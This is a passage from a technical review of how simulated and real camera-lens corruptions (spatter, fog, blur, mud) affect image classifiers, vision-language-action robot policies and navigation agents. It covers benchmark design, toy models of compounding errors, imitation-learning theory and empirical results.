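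Mintun and colleagues then assembled ten new corruptions that differed as much as possible from those in ImageNet-C but were about as hard for a network with standard training. The table shows average error rates that have not been divided by AlexNet's.

| Network | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
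| ResNet-50, AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which blends several common alterations, kept more than half of its ImageNet-C gain on the new set. Results also varied widely within the new set. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one wave-like pattern but by just over 2 on a pattern called inverse sparkles.

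Training on electronic noise is therefore unlikely to prepare a network for a patch of mud on the lens. An augmentation method called AutoAugment might help. It had the lowest error on images partly hidden by a checkerboard pattern, 43.8% compared with 49.4% for standard training. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because its shifts and rotations leave empty areas in the training images.

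The last two networks in the table do not rely mainly on augmentation. Neither did much worse on the new set, and the transformer did better. The weakly supervised network, which learned from a very large collection of loosely labelled photographs, had the lowest error on both sets. These models differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these matters most.

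Robot policies now use large pretrained encoders too. OpenVLA, one of the VLAs that Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *LIBERO-Plus*, combines two transformers, SigLIP and DINOv2, with a total of 600 million parameters. Scale and pretraining have helped with simulated corruptions, but in 2026 the real mud photographed by Park and colleagues still lowered the segmentation score of a network with a DINOv2 encoder by a quarter to more than half, even after training on dirty images.

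ImageNet-C may overstate how much lens faults harm a classifier. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an objection that the benchmark gives a model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even when the same corruption recurs many times. A robot with a greasy lens records the same smear in thousands of frames, so its software could adapt to it.

### What robot benchmarks kept and changed

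The best-known robot benchmarks reuse different parts of ImageNet-C. A project description on ecosyste.ms lists seven visual corruptions in the navigation benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including defocus blur, spatter and a cracked camera.

Fei and colleagues made LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the LIBERO manipulation tasks that varies lighting, camera position and other conditions. Its "sensor noise" category includes motion blur, Gaussian blur (to represent poor focus), zoom blur, glass blur and fog. The category has no spatter, frost or blocked regions, so its score does not measure how well a policy handles dirt on the lens. The supplement to the CVPR version, *LIBERO Plus* (2026), keeps the same definitions. According to Lee and colleagues, the original LIBERO-Plus corrupts only the scene camera. Their main experiments extend the corruptions to the wrist camera.

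Jiang and colleagues adapted ImageNet-C to indoor navigation. They simulate spatter with noise blobs at random places, and a foreign object, such as a smudge on the lens, with a black disc in the centre of the frame. Flare is a bright patch that fades outward from a random centre. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues cover the centre of the image with a black square. They simulate water drops with semi-transparent circles with Gaussian blur, at several random places.

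The robot benchmarks also summarise results differently. Jiang and colleagues divide an agent's performance under each corruption by the same agent's clean performance and average over the K corruptions:

PRS = (1/K) · (m₁/m₀ + … + m_K/m₀).

Here m₀ is the success rate or path-weighted score on clean images, and mₖ the same measure under corruption k. An agent that falls from 60% to 45% has a retention of 0.75, and one that falls from 20% to 18% has 0.90, even though the first agent still succeeds far more often. The mCE has the opposite weakness, since it rewards good performance on clean images.

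### How the imitations compare with real optics

Simulated fog resembles a dirty lens more than it resembles weather. Its formula multiplies the clean image by a constant and adds light, as in the equation by Gu and colleagues for lens dirt. It affects near and far objects alike, as a film on the lens does, whereas outdoor fog thickens with distance. At severity 1, however, it removes more contrast than the moderately dirty lens in the earlier example. Suppose that P is 0.5 everywhere, the rim of a cup has a brightness of 0.6 and the table has a brightness of 0.4. These values become 0.54 and 0.46, so the difference falls from 40% to 16% of their average, whereas the dirty lens left 29%. The simulated fog also does not depend on the lamps in the room, while a greasy lens produces more haze when a lamp comes into view. Real condensation also adds blur, which the formula leaves out.

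Simulated mud has sharper edges than real mud would have through most lenses. The spatter code removes every part of the mask below 0.8, so opacity jumps from zero to at least 80% between neighbouring pixels. The black disc and the black square also have abrupt edges. If a large patch of mud were on a protector 5 mm in front of a 2 mm aperture, its edge would fade over about 62 pixels of a 224-pixel image. At 50 mm, it would still fade over about 6 pixels. Small, nearly opaque spots are just as unrealistic for a close protector, because a speck smaller than the aperture casts a wide, faint shadow.

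Hard edges in a simulated lens fault could make a test too severe if a policy mistakes them for the edges of objects. Simulated water may make a test too easy. A semi-transparent circle leaves the rim of a cup faintly visible in its correct position, where the core of a real drop would leave no trace of it. The turquoise water in ImageNet-C does not bend light at all.

Blur functions also apply the same blur to every pixel. When a wrist camera focused on the table approaches a cup, the cup blurs and the table behind it stays sharp. Defocus blur in ImageNet-C would blur both equally, which was hard to avoid because the photographs had no depth information. A robot simulator can calculate the distance to every visible surface, so it could use the lens formula to set the blur for each pixel separately.

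The simulated blur is often extreme for a small camera. The wrist camera in the earlier example spread each point of a cup 100 mm away over 2 to 3 pixels of the 224-pixel image. The mildest defocus setting in ImageNet-C spreads each point over 7 pixels. The cup would have to be about 41 mm from the lens to look that blurred, and about 14 mm away to match severity 5. A jammed focusing mechanism could have a similar effect at normal distances. If the focus were stuck at 40 mm, each point of a cup half a metre away would spread over about 8 pixels.

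### Drops that jump between frames

The spatter function draws a new pattern on every call. This adds useful variety to separate photographs, but in a robot's camera stream the drops would jump around from frame to frame unless the benchmark saved the pattern or reset the random number generator.

Drops that change position every frame hide much less over time than drops that stay fixed. At severity 3, a given pixel has about a 24% chance of being covered. The chance that it is covered in three consecutive frames is 0.24³, or 1.4%, if the drops move, but still 24% if they are fixed. A policy that combines several recent images could therefore recover most of the scene from moving drops, and even a policy without memory gets a different view each time it predicts.

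Hefny and colleagues use a fixed dirt pattern, which stays the same from frame to frame. The central disc and square do too, because they have no random position. Jiang and colleagues fix the type of corruption for each training episode, but this is not enough to keep the blobs still. Glass blur and fog in LIBERO-Plus can also change between frames, because the standard functions for both use new random numbers at each call.

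### Severity levels are not interchangeable

LIBERO-Plus uses the same kinds of settings as ImageNet-C, but with different values. In the table, the ImageNet-C values come from YAMLE, the values for levels 3 and 5 of LIBERO-Plus come from Lee and colleagues, and the strongest values come from Fei and colleagues.

| Setting | ImageNet-C, severity 3 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | LIBERO-Plus, level 3 | LIBERO-Plus, level 5 | LIBERO-Plus, strongest |
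|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Glass blur, largest shift in pixels | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fog, strength c | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The LIBERO-Plus and ImageNet-C scales agree on Gaussian blur at level 3 but not on fog, where LIBERO-Plus level 3 is as strong as ImageNet-C severity 1. Papers also describe the LIBERO-Plus blur levels differently. Fei and colleagues give levels 1 to 5, with σ rising from 1 to 10 pixels, while Lee and colleagues use levels up to 7 and give a σ of 5 for level 5. Anyone comparing blur results from two papers needs the value of σ as well as the level.

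Comparing defocus blur with Gaussian blur requires a conversion. A uniform disc of radius r, which models defocus, spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian with σ = r/2. The strongest defocus blur in ImageNet-C has a radius of 10 pixels, equivalent to a σ of about 5 pixels. The strongest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus is twice as wide.

The same σ has less effect on a larger image. A σ of 5 pixels is 2.2% of the width of a 224-pixel image but 1.0% of the width of the 480-pixel Meta-World frames that Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues use. Shrinking such a frame to 224 pixels afterwards for the policy reduces σ to 2.3 pixels. The ImageNet-C code uses smaller values for small images, with a maximum σ of 1.5 for 64-pixel images, but the copy in YAMLE applies a single set of values to all larger images.

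## How one corrupted frame becomes a wrong action and a failed episode

A smear on the lens makes an episode fail only if the resulting error in the arm's motion is too large for later actions to correct.

### Inside the network

Fu and colleagues compared the features that VLAs compute from clean and corrupted images at each stage. They attribute a substantial part of the difference to the projector, the component between the visual encoder and the language model. Developers usually freeze the encoder during robot training to preserve what it learned from a much larger image collection. Any distortion that a smear causes in the encoder's output then passes directly to the projector. The projector is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of fully connected layers, and has no mechanism for discarding irrelevant input. Fu and colleagues compare it to a filter that lets every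 frequency through.

A toy calculation shows how such a projector could enlarge a disturbance. Suppose the encoder represents a clean image of a cup as (1, 0), and blur changes this to (1, 0.1), which turns the vector by about 6 degrees. If the projector multiplies the second number by 5, its output is (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from the clean output. The second number is always close to zero in clean images, so training would not have kept that multiplier small.

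Stronger evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who replaced the MLP with a projector that also filters its input and trained the model without any corrupted images. On LIBERO-Spatial, the task group that varies the layout, success at severity 5 rose from 58.5% to 82.0%, while clean success stayed at about 96%. This links the projector to task success as well as feature drift. It does not prove that the damage starts in the projector, because a filter there could also remove disturbances that came from the encoder. With the filter alone, the robot completed an average of only 1.64 of the five instructions in a clean CALVIN sequence, compared with 4.17 when an ordinary MLP ran alongside it. The MLP apparently passes on spatial detail that the arm needs, along with the corruption.

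Feature drift also doesn't reliably indicate a wrong action. A smear may change how the table's grain looks without affecting the gripper's movement, while a much smaller change in the apparent position of the cup's rim moves the gripper sideways. Still, when Lee and colleagues replayed a VLA's clean runs with corrupted images, its predicted movements shifted at the first corrupted frame.

### Reaching for a cup in one dimension

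Let x be the gripper's sideways distance from the cup. Suppose that at each step the policy closes a fifth of the distance it perceives:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · p(t), with k = 0.2,

where p is the perceived distance. With clean images p equals x, and the distance shrinks by 20% per step. If the policy misreads a single frame by 1 cm, the gripper moves 2 mm off course, and ten clean steps reduce this to 0.2 mm.

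Now suppose a smear shifts every reading by the same 1 cm, so that p = x + 1. The gripper stops when p is zero, at x = −1, and misses the cup by 1 cm. The miss stays at 1 cm however long the episode lasts, and a larger k only brings the gripper to the wrong place sooner.

Sensor noise behaves differently. If each frame has its own random misreading with a standard deviation of 1 cm, successive errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the miss settles at

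√(k/(2 − k)) = 0.33 cm.

This averaging depends on the small steps. With k = 1, the gripper would jump to the cup position estimated from the latest image, and the typical miss would be 1 cm again.

Suppose the open gripper has 1 cm of clearance on each side of the cup. Independent noise would rarely use up that clearance, since 1 cm is three standard deviations, but the constant misreading uses up all of it on every attempt. A persistent error therefore does harm even without compounding. A fixed smear doesn't always cause a constant misreading, though, because the scene behind it changes as the camera moves.

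### Under-reading the deviation

The example so far assumes that the policy registers its own drift in full. Let it register only part:

p(t) = (1 − c) · x(t) + b.

The term b is the misreading when the gripper is exactly in line with the cup, and c is the share of any real deviation that the policy misses. Demonstrations contain few large deviations, so c may be well above zero even with a clean lens, and a smear could raise it further. When an image is ambiguous, a policy trained to minimise average error tends towards the average demonstrated action, which is too small a correction for a gripper far off course.

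Substituting this into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = [1 − k(1 − c)] · x(t) − k · b.

The factor in square brackets determines whether an error shrinks or grows. The table shows the miss for a misreading of b = 1 mm, starting from perfect alignment.

| c | Factor per step | Miss after 20 steps | Miss after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 1 mm |
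| 0.8 | 0.96 | 2.8 mm | 4.4 mm | 5 mm |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 mm | 10 mm | grows by 0.2 mm per step |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 11 mm | 23 cm | grows by about 10% per step |

If c is below 1, the miss levels off at b/(1 − c). At c = 0.8, that limit is five times b, which could be enough to spoil a grasp.

A wrist camera could produce c = 1 if the policy treated the edge of a smear as the rim of the cup. The perceived offset would then stay the same however far the gripper travelled, so the arm would keep moving in one direction. Joint readings would not correct this because they do not locate the cup.

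At c = 1.5 the policy steers the wrong way, so a gripper to the right of the cup moves further right, and each step makes the next error larger. This is the only one of the four cases in which errors compound in the full sense. It might happen if the view from the right resembled demonstrations of reaching for a different object.

### A threshold between recovery and failure

In a real policy, c is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Suppose it is zero when the gripper is aligned and rises in proportion to the deviation, reaching 1 at 4 cm. When the gripper is m centimetres off, the policy then registers a deviation of (1 − m/4) · m centimetres. This peaks at 1 cm when m = 2 and falls off on either side.

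With a misreading of 0.75 cm, the gripper settles 1 cm from the cup. If something knocks it further out, it returns to that position as long as it stays within 3 cm of the cup. Past 3 cm, the correction is weaker than the misreading, so the gripper moves away and does not return.

With a misreading of 1.1 cm, the gripper's error never settles, because the policy never registers more than 1 cm of deviation. The error grows slowly around 2 cm, then faster, and passes 4 cm after about 80 steps. After 30 steps the gripper is still less than 2 cm off, so an observer who stopped the trial then might expect it to recover.

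The numbers are invented, but a threshold like this appears whenever the policy's corrections weaken as the robot moves away from the demonstrated path. This is one possible reason similar smears can have very different results. Contact can also push an episode over the threshold in a single step, for example when a finger knocks the cup 3 cm sideways.

### How fast errors can grow in theory

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

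J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J is the total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

The bound contains T² because a mistake can come at any of T steps and may lead to an unfamiliar state, where the policy could fail at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, whereas isolated mistakes would add up to only 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence prediction problem where mistakes do grow this way. Each output becomes the next input, and their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes at these values. Still, the bound is an upper limit, and the extra cost may be far lower in tasks where the policy can easily recover from mistakes.

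A second quantity, u, depends on how forgiving the task is. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A competent operator can correct a gripper that is 1 cm off in a few extra steps, but a broken cup ruins the rest of the episode, so u can be anything up to T. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations it encounters when acting on its own, its extra cost is at most uTε. When u is small, this bound grows only in proportion to T.

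Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm to obtain such a policy. It runs the current policy, has the expert label every situation the policy reaches with the right action, adds these labeled situations to the training data and trains again. The guarantee holds only if the expert can label these situations over many rounds and a policy can fit all the collected data with low error. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, but the training losses of deep networks generally aren't. The guarantee does not extend to a dirty lens if the robot collects all its data through a clean one.

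A dirty lens raises ε even where the robot is exactly on the demonstrated path. In the replays by Lee and colleagues, for example, the situations came from clean runs and only the images differed. If a smear raises ε from 0.1% to 1%, both T²ε and uTε become ten times as large with no change in T. A large loss under a dirty lens is therefore not in itself evidence of compounding.

### Continuous actions

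The T² bound counts any departure from the demonstrator, however small, as a full mistake. This suits a video game with a few buttons but not a robot arm, where moving 20.1 mm instead of 20.0 mm would count as fully wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that when actions are continuous, a learner can come very close to the demonstrator and still never match it exactly. ε is then 1, and the bound becomes T², which exceeds the largest possible cost, T.

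They measure the size of the errors instead. Their main theorem shows that for some tasks of H steps, the error in operation is at least about 1.05^H times the smallest achievable training error, up to a ceiling. That factor is 11 over 50 steps and 131 over 100. These tasks look harmless because disturbances die out by themselves, the demonstrator's actions vary smoothly with the situation, and the demonstrator steers stably.

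The theorem applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations, provided the resulting policy is "simple". Such a policy acts on the current state alone and responds smoothly to it, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

The proof constructs two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. Corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the demonstrator must correct in the wrong direction in at least one of them, as in the reaching example with c = 1.5. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies eventually did worse than sending no commands.

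This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent it. If the policy and the robot are stable together, the error in operation stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task. That multiple contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the proportion of a disturbance that remains after each step. In the reaching example, the factor is 5 for c = 0 and 25 for c = 0.8, which matches the fivefold difference in the final misses. Cloning also avoids compounding if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. If they are concentrated on that path and the system is unstable without steering, like a pole balanced on end, no method may be able to prevent the error from growing exponentially.

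These theorems assume that the policy receives the exact state of the system, which a camera with a smeared lens does not provide. The theorems therefore describe how an action error can grow, but not how large an initial error the smear causes.

### Fewer decisions, later corrections

In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the VLA SmolVLA predicted 50 actions at a time, and the robot executed 8 of them before the next prediction. An episode of 400 actions therefore needs 50 predictions instead of 400. If T counts predictions, T² falls by a factor of 64. The gain is smaller than that because eight actions are harder to predict correctly than one, so ε rises.

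Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a different reason why chunks help. They prove that if the robot executes long enough chunks, its total error stays within a constant multiple of the training error, regardless of task length. The guarantee requires the robot to be stable while it moves without new observations. An arm that receives target positions for its gripper is usually stable in this way, because a fast low-level controller pulls the gripper towards each target. The guarantee does not apply if the robot predicts a long chunk but executes only the first action.

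Their experiment on a simulated tool-hanging task is consistent with this. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised success sharply, while the number of actions predicted had much less effect. The policies received exact states instead of images, so missing visual information does not explain the benefit.

The reaching example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the policy receives an image every eighth step and uses it to plan its usual approach, which covers 83% of the perceived distance over the chunk.

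| Misreading | New image every step | New image every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, 1 cm | 2 mm off course | 8.3 mm off course |
| Independent noise, 1 cm | 0.33 cm miss | 0.84 cm miss |
| Constant 1 cm, c = 0 | 1 cm miss | 1 cm miss |
| Constant 1 mm, c = 1.5, after 48 steps | 19 cm miss | 14 mm miss |

Action chunks limit a runaway error because the policy has fewer opportunities to steer the wrong way. They worsen the effects of noise and single bad frames because each image controls more of the movement. If the policy otherwise corrects properly, a constant misreading has the same result with or without chunks.

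The table doesn't account for unexpected events, such as a cup sliding when a finger touches it. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the physical arm executed 25 actions at a time, at 30 per second, so it could keep reaching for the cup's old position for 0.83 seconds. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Bidirectional Decoding* that no chunk length is best in all conditions, because longer chunks follow the demonstrator's strategy more consistently but shorter ones allow a faster response to unexpected events. A smear on the lens makes such events more frequent by causing more fumbled contacts, so the best chunk length for a clean lens may be too long for a dirty one.

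### Stages multiply

Long tasks also fail more often because every stage must succeed, even if errors don't grow from one stage to the next. If a robot completes each of ten stages with probability 0.95, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per stage, the figure is about 0.90, so a small drop in reliability at each stage causes a large drop over the whole task.

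CALVIN gives an idea of the size of this effect, because the robot must finish each of five instructions before it receives the next. If it completes each one with the same probability p, independently of the others, the average number completed is p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. Fu and colleagues' baseline, a standard VLA, averaged 4.14 with clean images (p ≈ 0.94) and 3.23 with simulated mud, which was spatter at severity 5 (p ≈ 0.86). A loss of 8 percentage points per instruction would reduce the chance of finishing all five from 73% to 46%.

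The assumption of equal, independent stages may be wrong. A robot that finishes one instruction with its arm in an awkward position may be more likely to fail the next one, so problems would compound across stages. The average number of completed instructions cannot show whether this happened, but the completion rate at each position in the sequence could, if the same instructions appeared equally often at every position.

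### Success by time of onset

If errors compound over a whole episode, corruption that starts late should do little harm, and the damage should accelerate as exposure gets longer. Data from Lee and colleagues (October 2026) can test this. They ran SmolVLA on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10 with five corruptions: motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog. They applied each at level 5 to both cameras from a set point in the episode to the end. Their paper is about a method for adapting the policy, but the results here are for the unadapted baseline.

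The table compares their results with two simple curves, where f is the share of a clean run that remains when the corruption starts. The constant-rate curve, 71.5 · e^(−0.8f), applies if each further stretch of corruption ruins the same proportion of the episodes that would otherwise have succeeded. The rising-rate curve, 71.5 · e^(−0.8f²), applies if the rate of failure increases in proportion to the time since onset. The value 0.8 makes both curves match the result for corruption from the start.

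| Corruption starts at | Observed success | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of episode | 32.5% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| 10% of a clean run | 33.5% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 47.9% | 58.5% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Never | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for corruption starting at four points, from 10% to 75% of the way through a run. The constant-rate curve falls within all four intervals, while the rising-rate curve falls within none. Corruption confined to the last quarter of a run lowers the success rate by 17.6 percentage points, far more than slow growth from a small initial error would. Longer exposure to a roughly constant risk is enough to explain the averages.

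Errors could still compound on a shorter timescale. If a slight misalignment can grow into a dropped object within a few predictions, and this can happen at every stage of the task, the result over the whole episode looks like a constant rate. The final quarter may also contain a disproportionate amount of delicate work, such as placing an object, which would make late corruption unusually harmful and could hide a rising rate.

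Averaging over five corruptions could also distort the curve, because the most harmful ones ruin their episodes early and only the milder ones affect the later part. Results for each corruption separately avoid that problem. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, corruption began at a random point between 30% and 70% of the length of a clean run, so it covered about half the run on average. If corruption causes failures at a constant rate, and half a run of it leaves a fraction r of the clean success rate, a full run should leave about r².

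| Success under | Motion blur | Gaussian blur | Zoom blur | Glass blur | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption that clears after 8 predictions | 63.5% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Corruption from mid-episode to the end | 63.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 43.9% |
| Gradual build-up from the start | 62.5% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| Full strength from the start | 58.0% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 51.0% | 39.0% | 32.5% |

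The rule predicts 12% success for zoom blur at full exposure, close to the observed 11%. It predicts 30% for fog and 45% for glass blur, and the policy did better than predicted on both. Only Gaussian blur shows a hint of acceleration, with 3.5% observed and 9% predicted, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from 200 episodes.

### Corruption that clears or builds up

In the episodes behind the first row of the table, the corruption began at the same random points but ended after eight predictions, or 64 actions. Average success was 57.2%, so this brief corruption caused about half as much loss as corruption that lasted until the end of the episode. Even with clean images for the rest of the episode, the policy did not return to the success rate it had without corruption.

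The lasting loss shows that the unadapted policy often fails to recover, but not that its errors grow, since an object that falls to the floor during the corruption is lost at once. Motion blur caused a loss of about 8 points whether it cleared or stayed, so most of its harm seems to have occurred soon after onset, perhaps in a minority of episodes where the robot was about to grasp something.

In the gradual condition, the corruption rose from zero to full strength over the first eight predictions and stayed there. Success was 37.6%, about 5 points higher than with full corruption from the start. The few nearly clean early images helped a little, as expected from the lower exposure alone. This condition is more like a lens fogging up during a task than dust settling slowly. None of the five corruptions is a fixed patch of dirt, so the results may not apply to one.

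### Separating compounding from exposure

An experiment on compounding errors has to separate the harm caused directly by bad images from the harm caused by the unfamiliar situations that earlier errors led to. A simulator can do this because it can render the same situation with and without the smear. Researchers could run the robot with a smeared camera and, at each point it reaches, also compute the policy's action from a clean image. If these clean-image actions get worse relative to an expert's as the episode goes on, the robot has drifted into situations it cannot handle. If they stay good, the smear is causing all the harm directly.

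The test with corruption that clears could include another group of episodes. In these, the simulator would put the robot and the objects back where they would have been in a clean run after eight corrupted predictions. Any difference in success between these episodes and those without the reset would be due to the displacement. Repeating the test with 2, 4 and 16 corrupted predictions would show whether that difference grows faster than the number of corrupted predictions.

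Another way to test whether errors compound is to compare eight corrupted predictions in a row with eight scattered over the same part of the task. The two should do equal harm if each corrupted prediction carries an independent risk, but the unbroken run should be worse if errors compound, because it gives the policy no clean images in between from which to recover.

Researchers can't reset a physical robot that exactly, but they could change the training data to test whether the policy is failing to recover from mistakes. They could add demonstrations of recovery from awkward positions, all recorded through a clean lens. The policy would learn what to do after a mistake but nothing about smears. If the added demonstrations improved success more behind a dirty lens than behind a clean one, part of the original drop in success probably came from a failure to recover.

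## Navigation: comparing losses in classification with losses in control

In 2021, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether classification results carry over to robots by applying the same corruptions to a classifier and to their simulated navigation robot, then comparing the losses. Their agents are small by current standards, but the comparison is unusually direct because the classifier and the agents shared a visual encoder.

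That encoder was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs. In the classification test, it labelled ImageNet's validation images. The robot used the same encoder with its weights frozen, and further layers turned its output into movements. These layers were trained with reinforcement learning in 60 simulated apartments, and the robot was tested in 15 others. The tests comprised 1,100 episodes of PointNav, where the robot drives to given coordinates, and 1,095 of ObjectNav, where it looks for a named kind of object.

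### The same corruptions in both tests

Four of the seven visual corruptions came from ImageNet-C: spatter, defocus, motion blur and speckle noise. The others were low light, a cracked lens and a field of view narrowed from 79 to 39.5 degrees. The table gives classification accuracy and navigation success rates, at severity 5 for corruptions that have a severity setting. Some agents also had a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. Its images were not corrupted.

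| Corruption | Classifier | PointNav, colour only | PointNav, with depth | ObjectNav, colour only | ObjectNav, with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Cracked lens | 57.7% | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Narrowed view | 45.4% | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Low light | 35.8% | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Spatter | 19.7% | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
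| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Defocus | 9.4% | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Defocus cut the classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 9.4%, but PointNav success with a colour camera fell only from 98.8% to 75.9%. The classifier was about twice as accurate with spatter as with defocus, but the PointNav agent succeeded less than half as often with spatter as with defocus.

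### How well accuracy predicts success

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two tests put the corruptions in the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd²/(n³ − n),

where n is the number of corruptions and d is the difference between a corruption's ranks in the two tests. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Defocus, for example, ranks sixth for the classifier and fourth for PointNav, so its d is 2.

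The squared differences add up to 54 for PointNav with a colour camera, giving a ρ of 0.04, and to 44 for ObjectNav, giving a ρ of 0.21. The classifier's results are therefore almost no help in predicting which corruptions harm these agents most. The two navigation tasks agree better with each other, with a ρ of 0.54.

Two corruptions, the narrowed view and spatter, cause most of the mismatch for PointNav. Leaving out the narrowed view raises ρ to 0.31. This is reasonable because ImageNet photographs can't be retaken through a narrower lens, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues cropped them instead, which is not quite the same test. Leaving out spatter as well raises ρ to 0.6. Both corruptions remove or cover part of the scene, as dirt does, and both harm the agent more than the classifier's results would suggest.

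These correlations are rough. With seven points, ρ would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the data can't rule out a moderate relationship. At severity 5, the classifier's three lowest scores are within 2.3 percentage points of each other, and small changes could reorder them. The ObjectNav scores are just as close together. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged three runs, spatter and the cracked lens swapped ranks, which lowers ρ for ObjectNav from 0.21 to 0.11. The comparison also covers only one small encoder.

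### What each task needs from the image

Because a PointNav agent has position and compass readings, it needs the camera mainly to find a way around walls and furniture. Severe defocus spreads each point over about 21 pixels of a 224-pixel image, but a doorway 75 pixels wide would still appear as a gap. The classifier, however, has to choose among 1,000 labels, many of which differ mainly in fine detail that the blur removes.

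Spatter leaves much of the image detail intact between the blobs, so a classifier can sometimes name an object from the visible parts. For a moving robot, a blob may hide a doorway or look like an obstacle. Most of the harm had already occurred at severity 3, where PointNav success was 38.4%, compared with 94.6% under defocus at the same severity. In the standard ImageNet-C code, spatter is water at severity 3 and mud at severity 5, so water and mud seem to impair the agent about equally.

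Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects, on images from the same family of simulators. Its detection score out of 100 fell from 62.9 to 8.0 under spatter and to 6.6 in low light. Spatter greatly impaired the PointNav agent, but low light hardly affected it. These results make it less likely that the mismatch comes only from the difference between photographs and simulated rooms.

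ObjectNav depends more on recognition than PointNav does, because the agent has to identify a target object, such as a mug. The agent also has no position sensor. Every corruption reduced the colour-only agent's success rate by about two-thirds or more, including low light and motion blur, which barely affected PointNav.

A further experiment suggests that images with spatter still contained the information the PointNav agent needed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the agent further, with rewards, for about 166,000 steps in the test apartments with corrupted images. Success rose to 91.8% under spatter, 97.2% under defocus and 96.5% with a cracked lens, but only to 72.9% with the narrowed view. The original agent apparently failed under spatter because it had never learned to interpret such images. However, part of the gain may have come from practising in the test apartments.

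### Depth cameras and position sensors

Adding a clean depth camera raised PointNav success under spatter from 33.6% to 98.9%. The depth image showed where the agent could drive, and the agent's sensors provided the goal's location, so it hardly needed the colour image. In ObjectNav, depth raised success under spatter only from 6.8% to 21.1%, compared with 35.6% for clean images. A depth camera can detect an object on a shelf, but the object's shape alone may not be enough to identify it as a spray bottle.

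Position information also matters, as a test of Occupancy Anticipation shows. This agent builds a map as it drives and won the 2020 Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition. When sensors and movements were otherwise perfect, spatter cut the success rate of its colour-only version from 88.9% to 47.5% and lengthened the average episode from 241 to 728 steps. Spatter did not affect the version with depth.

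Depth protected the agent much less under the competition's own conditions, where it also had to estimate its own position. These conditions removed the exact position reading and added noise to the robot's movements and sensors. The version with depth succeeded in 65.9% of episodes with the competition's standard image noise, but in only 41.6% when spatter replaced that noise.

Both experiments kept spatter off the depth images. On a real robot, the colour and depth cameras often sit behind the same window, so mud could cover both.

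### Collisions and failure to stop

To see how episodes failed, Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted collisions and recorded how close the agents came to their goals. With defocus and speckle noise, agents collided more often than with clean images and did not get as close to their goals. The analysis did not include spatter, so it doesn't show whether blobs made agents hit furniture or avoid obstacles that weren't there.

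The agents also had to decide when to stop. PointNav agents rarely had trouble with this, since they could use their coordinates to determine when they had arrived. ObjectNav agents often stopped too early or failed to stop when the object was in view and within range.

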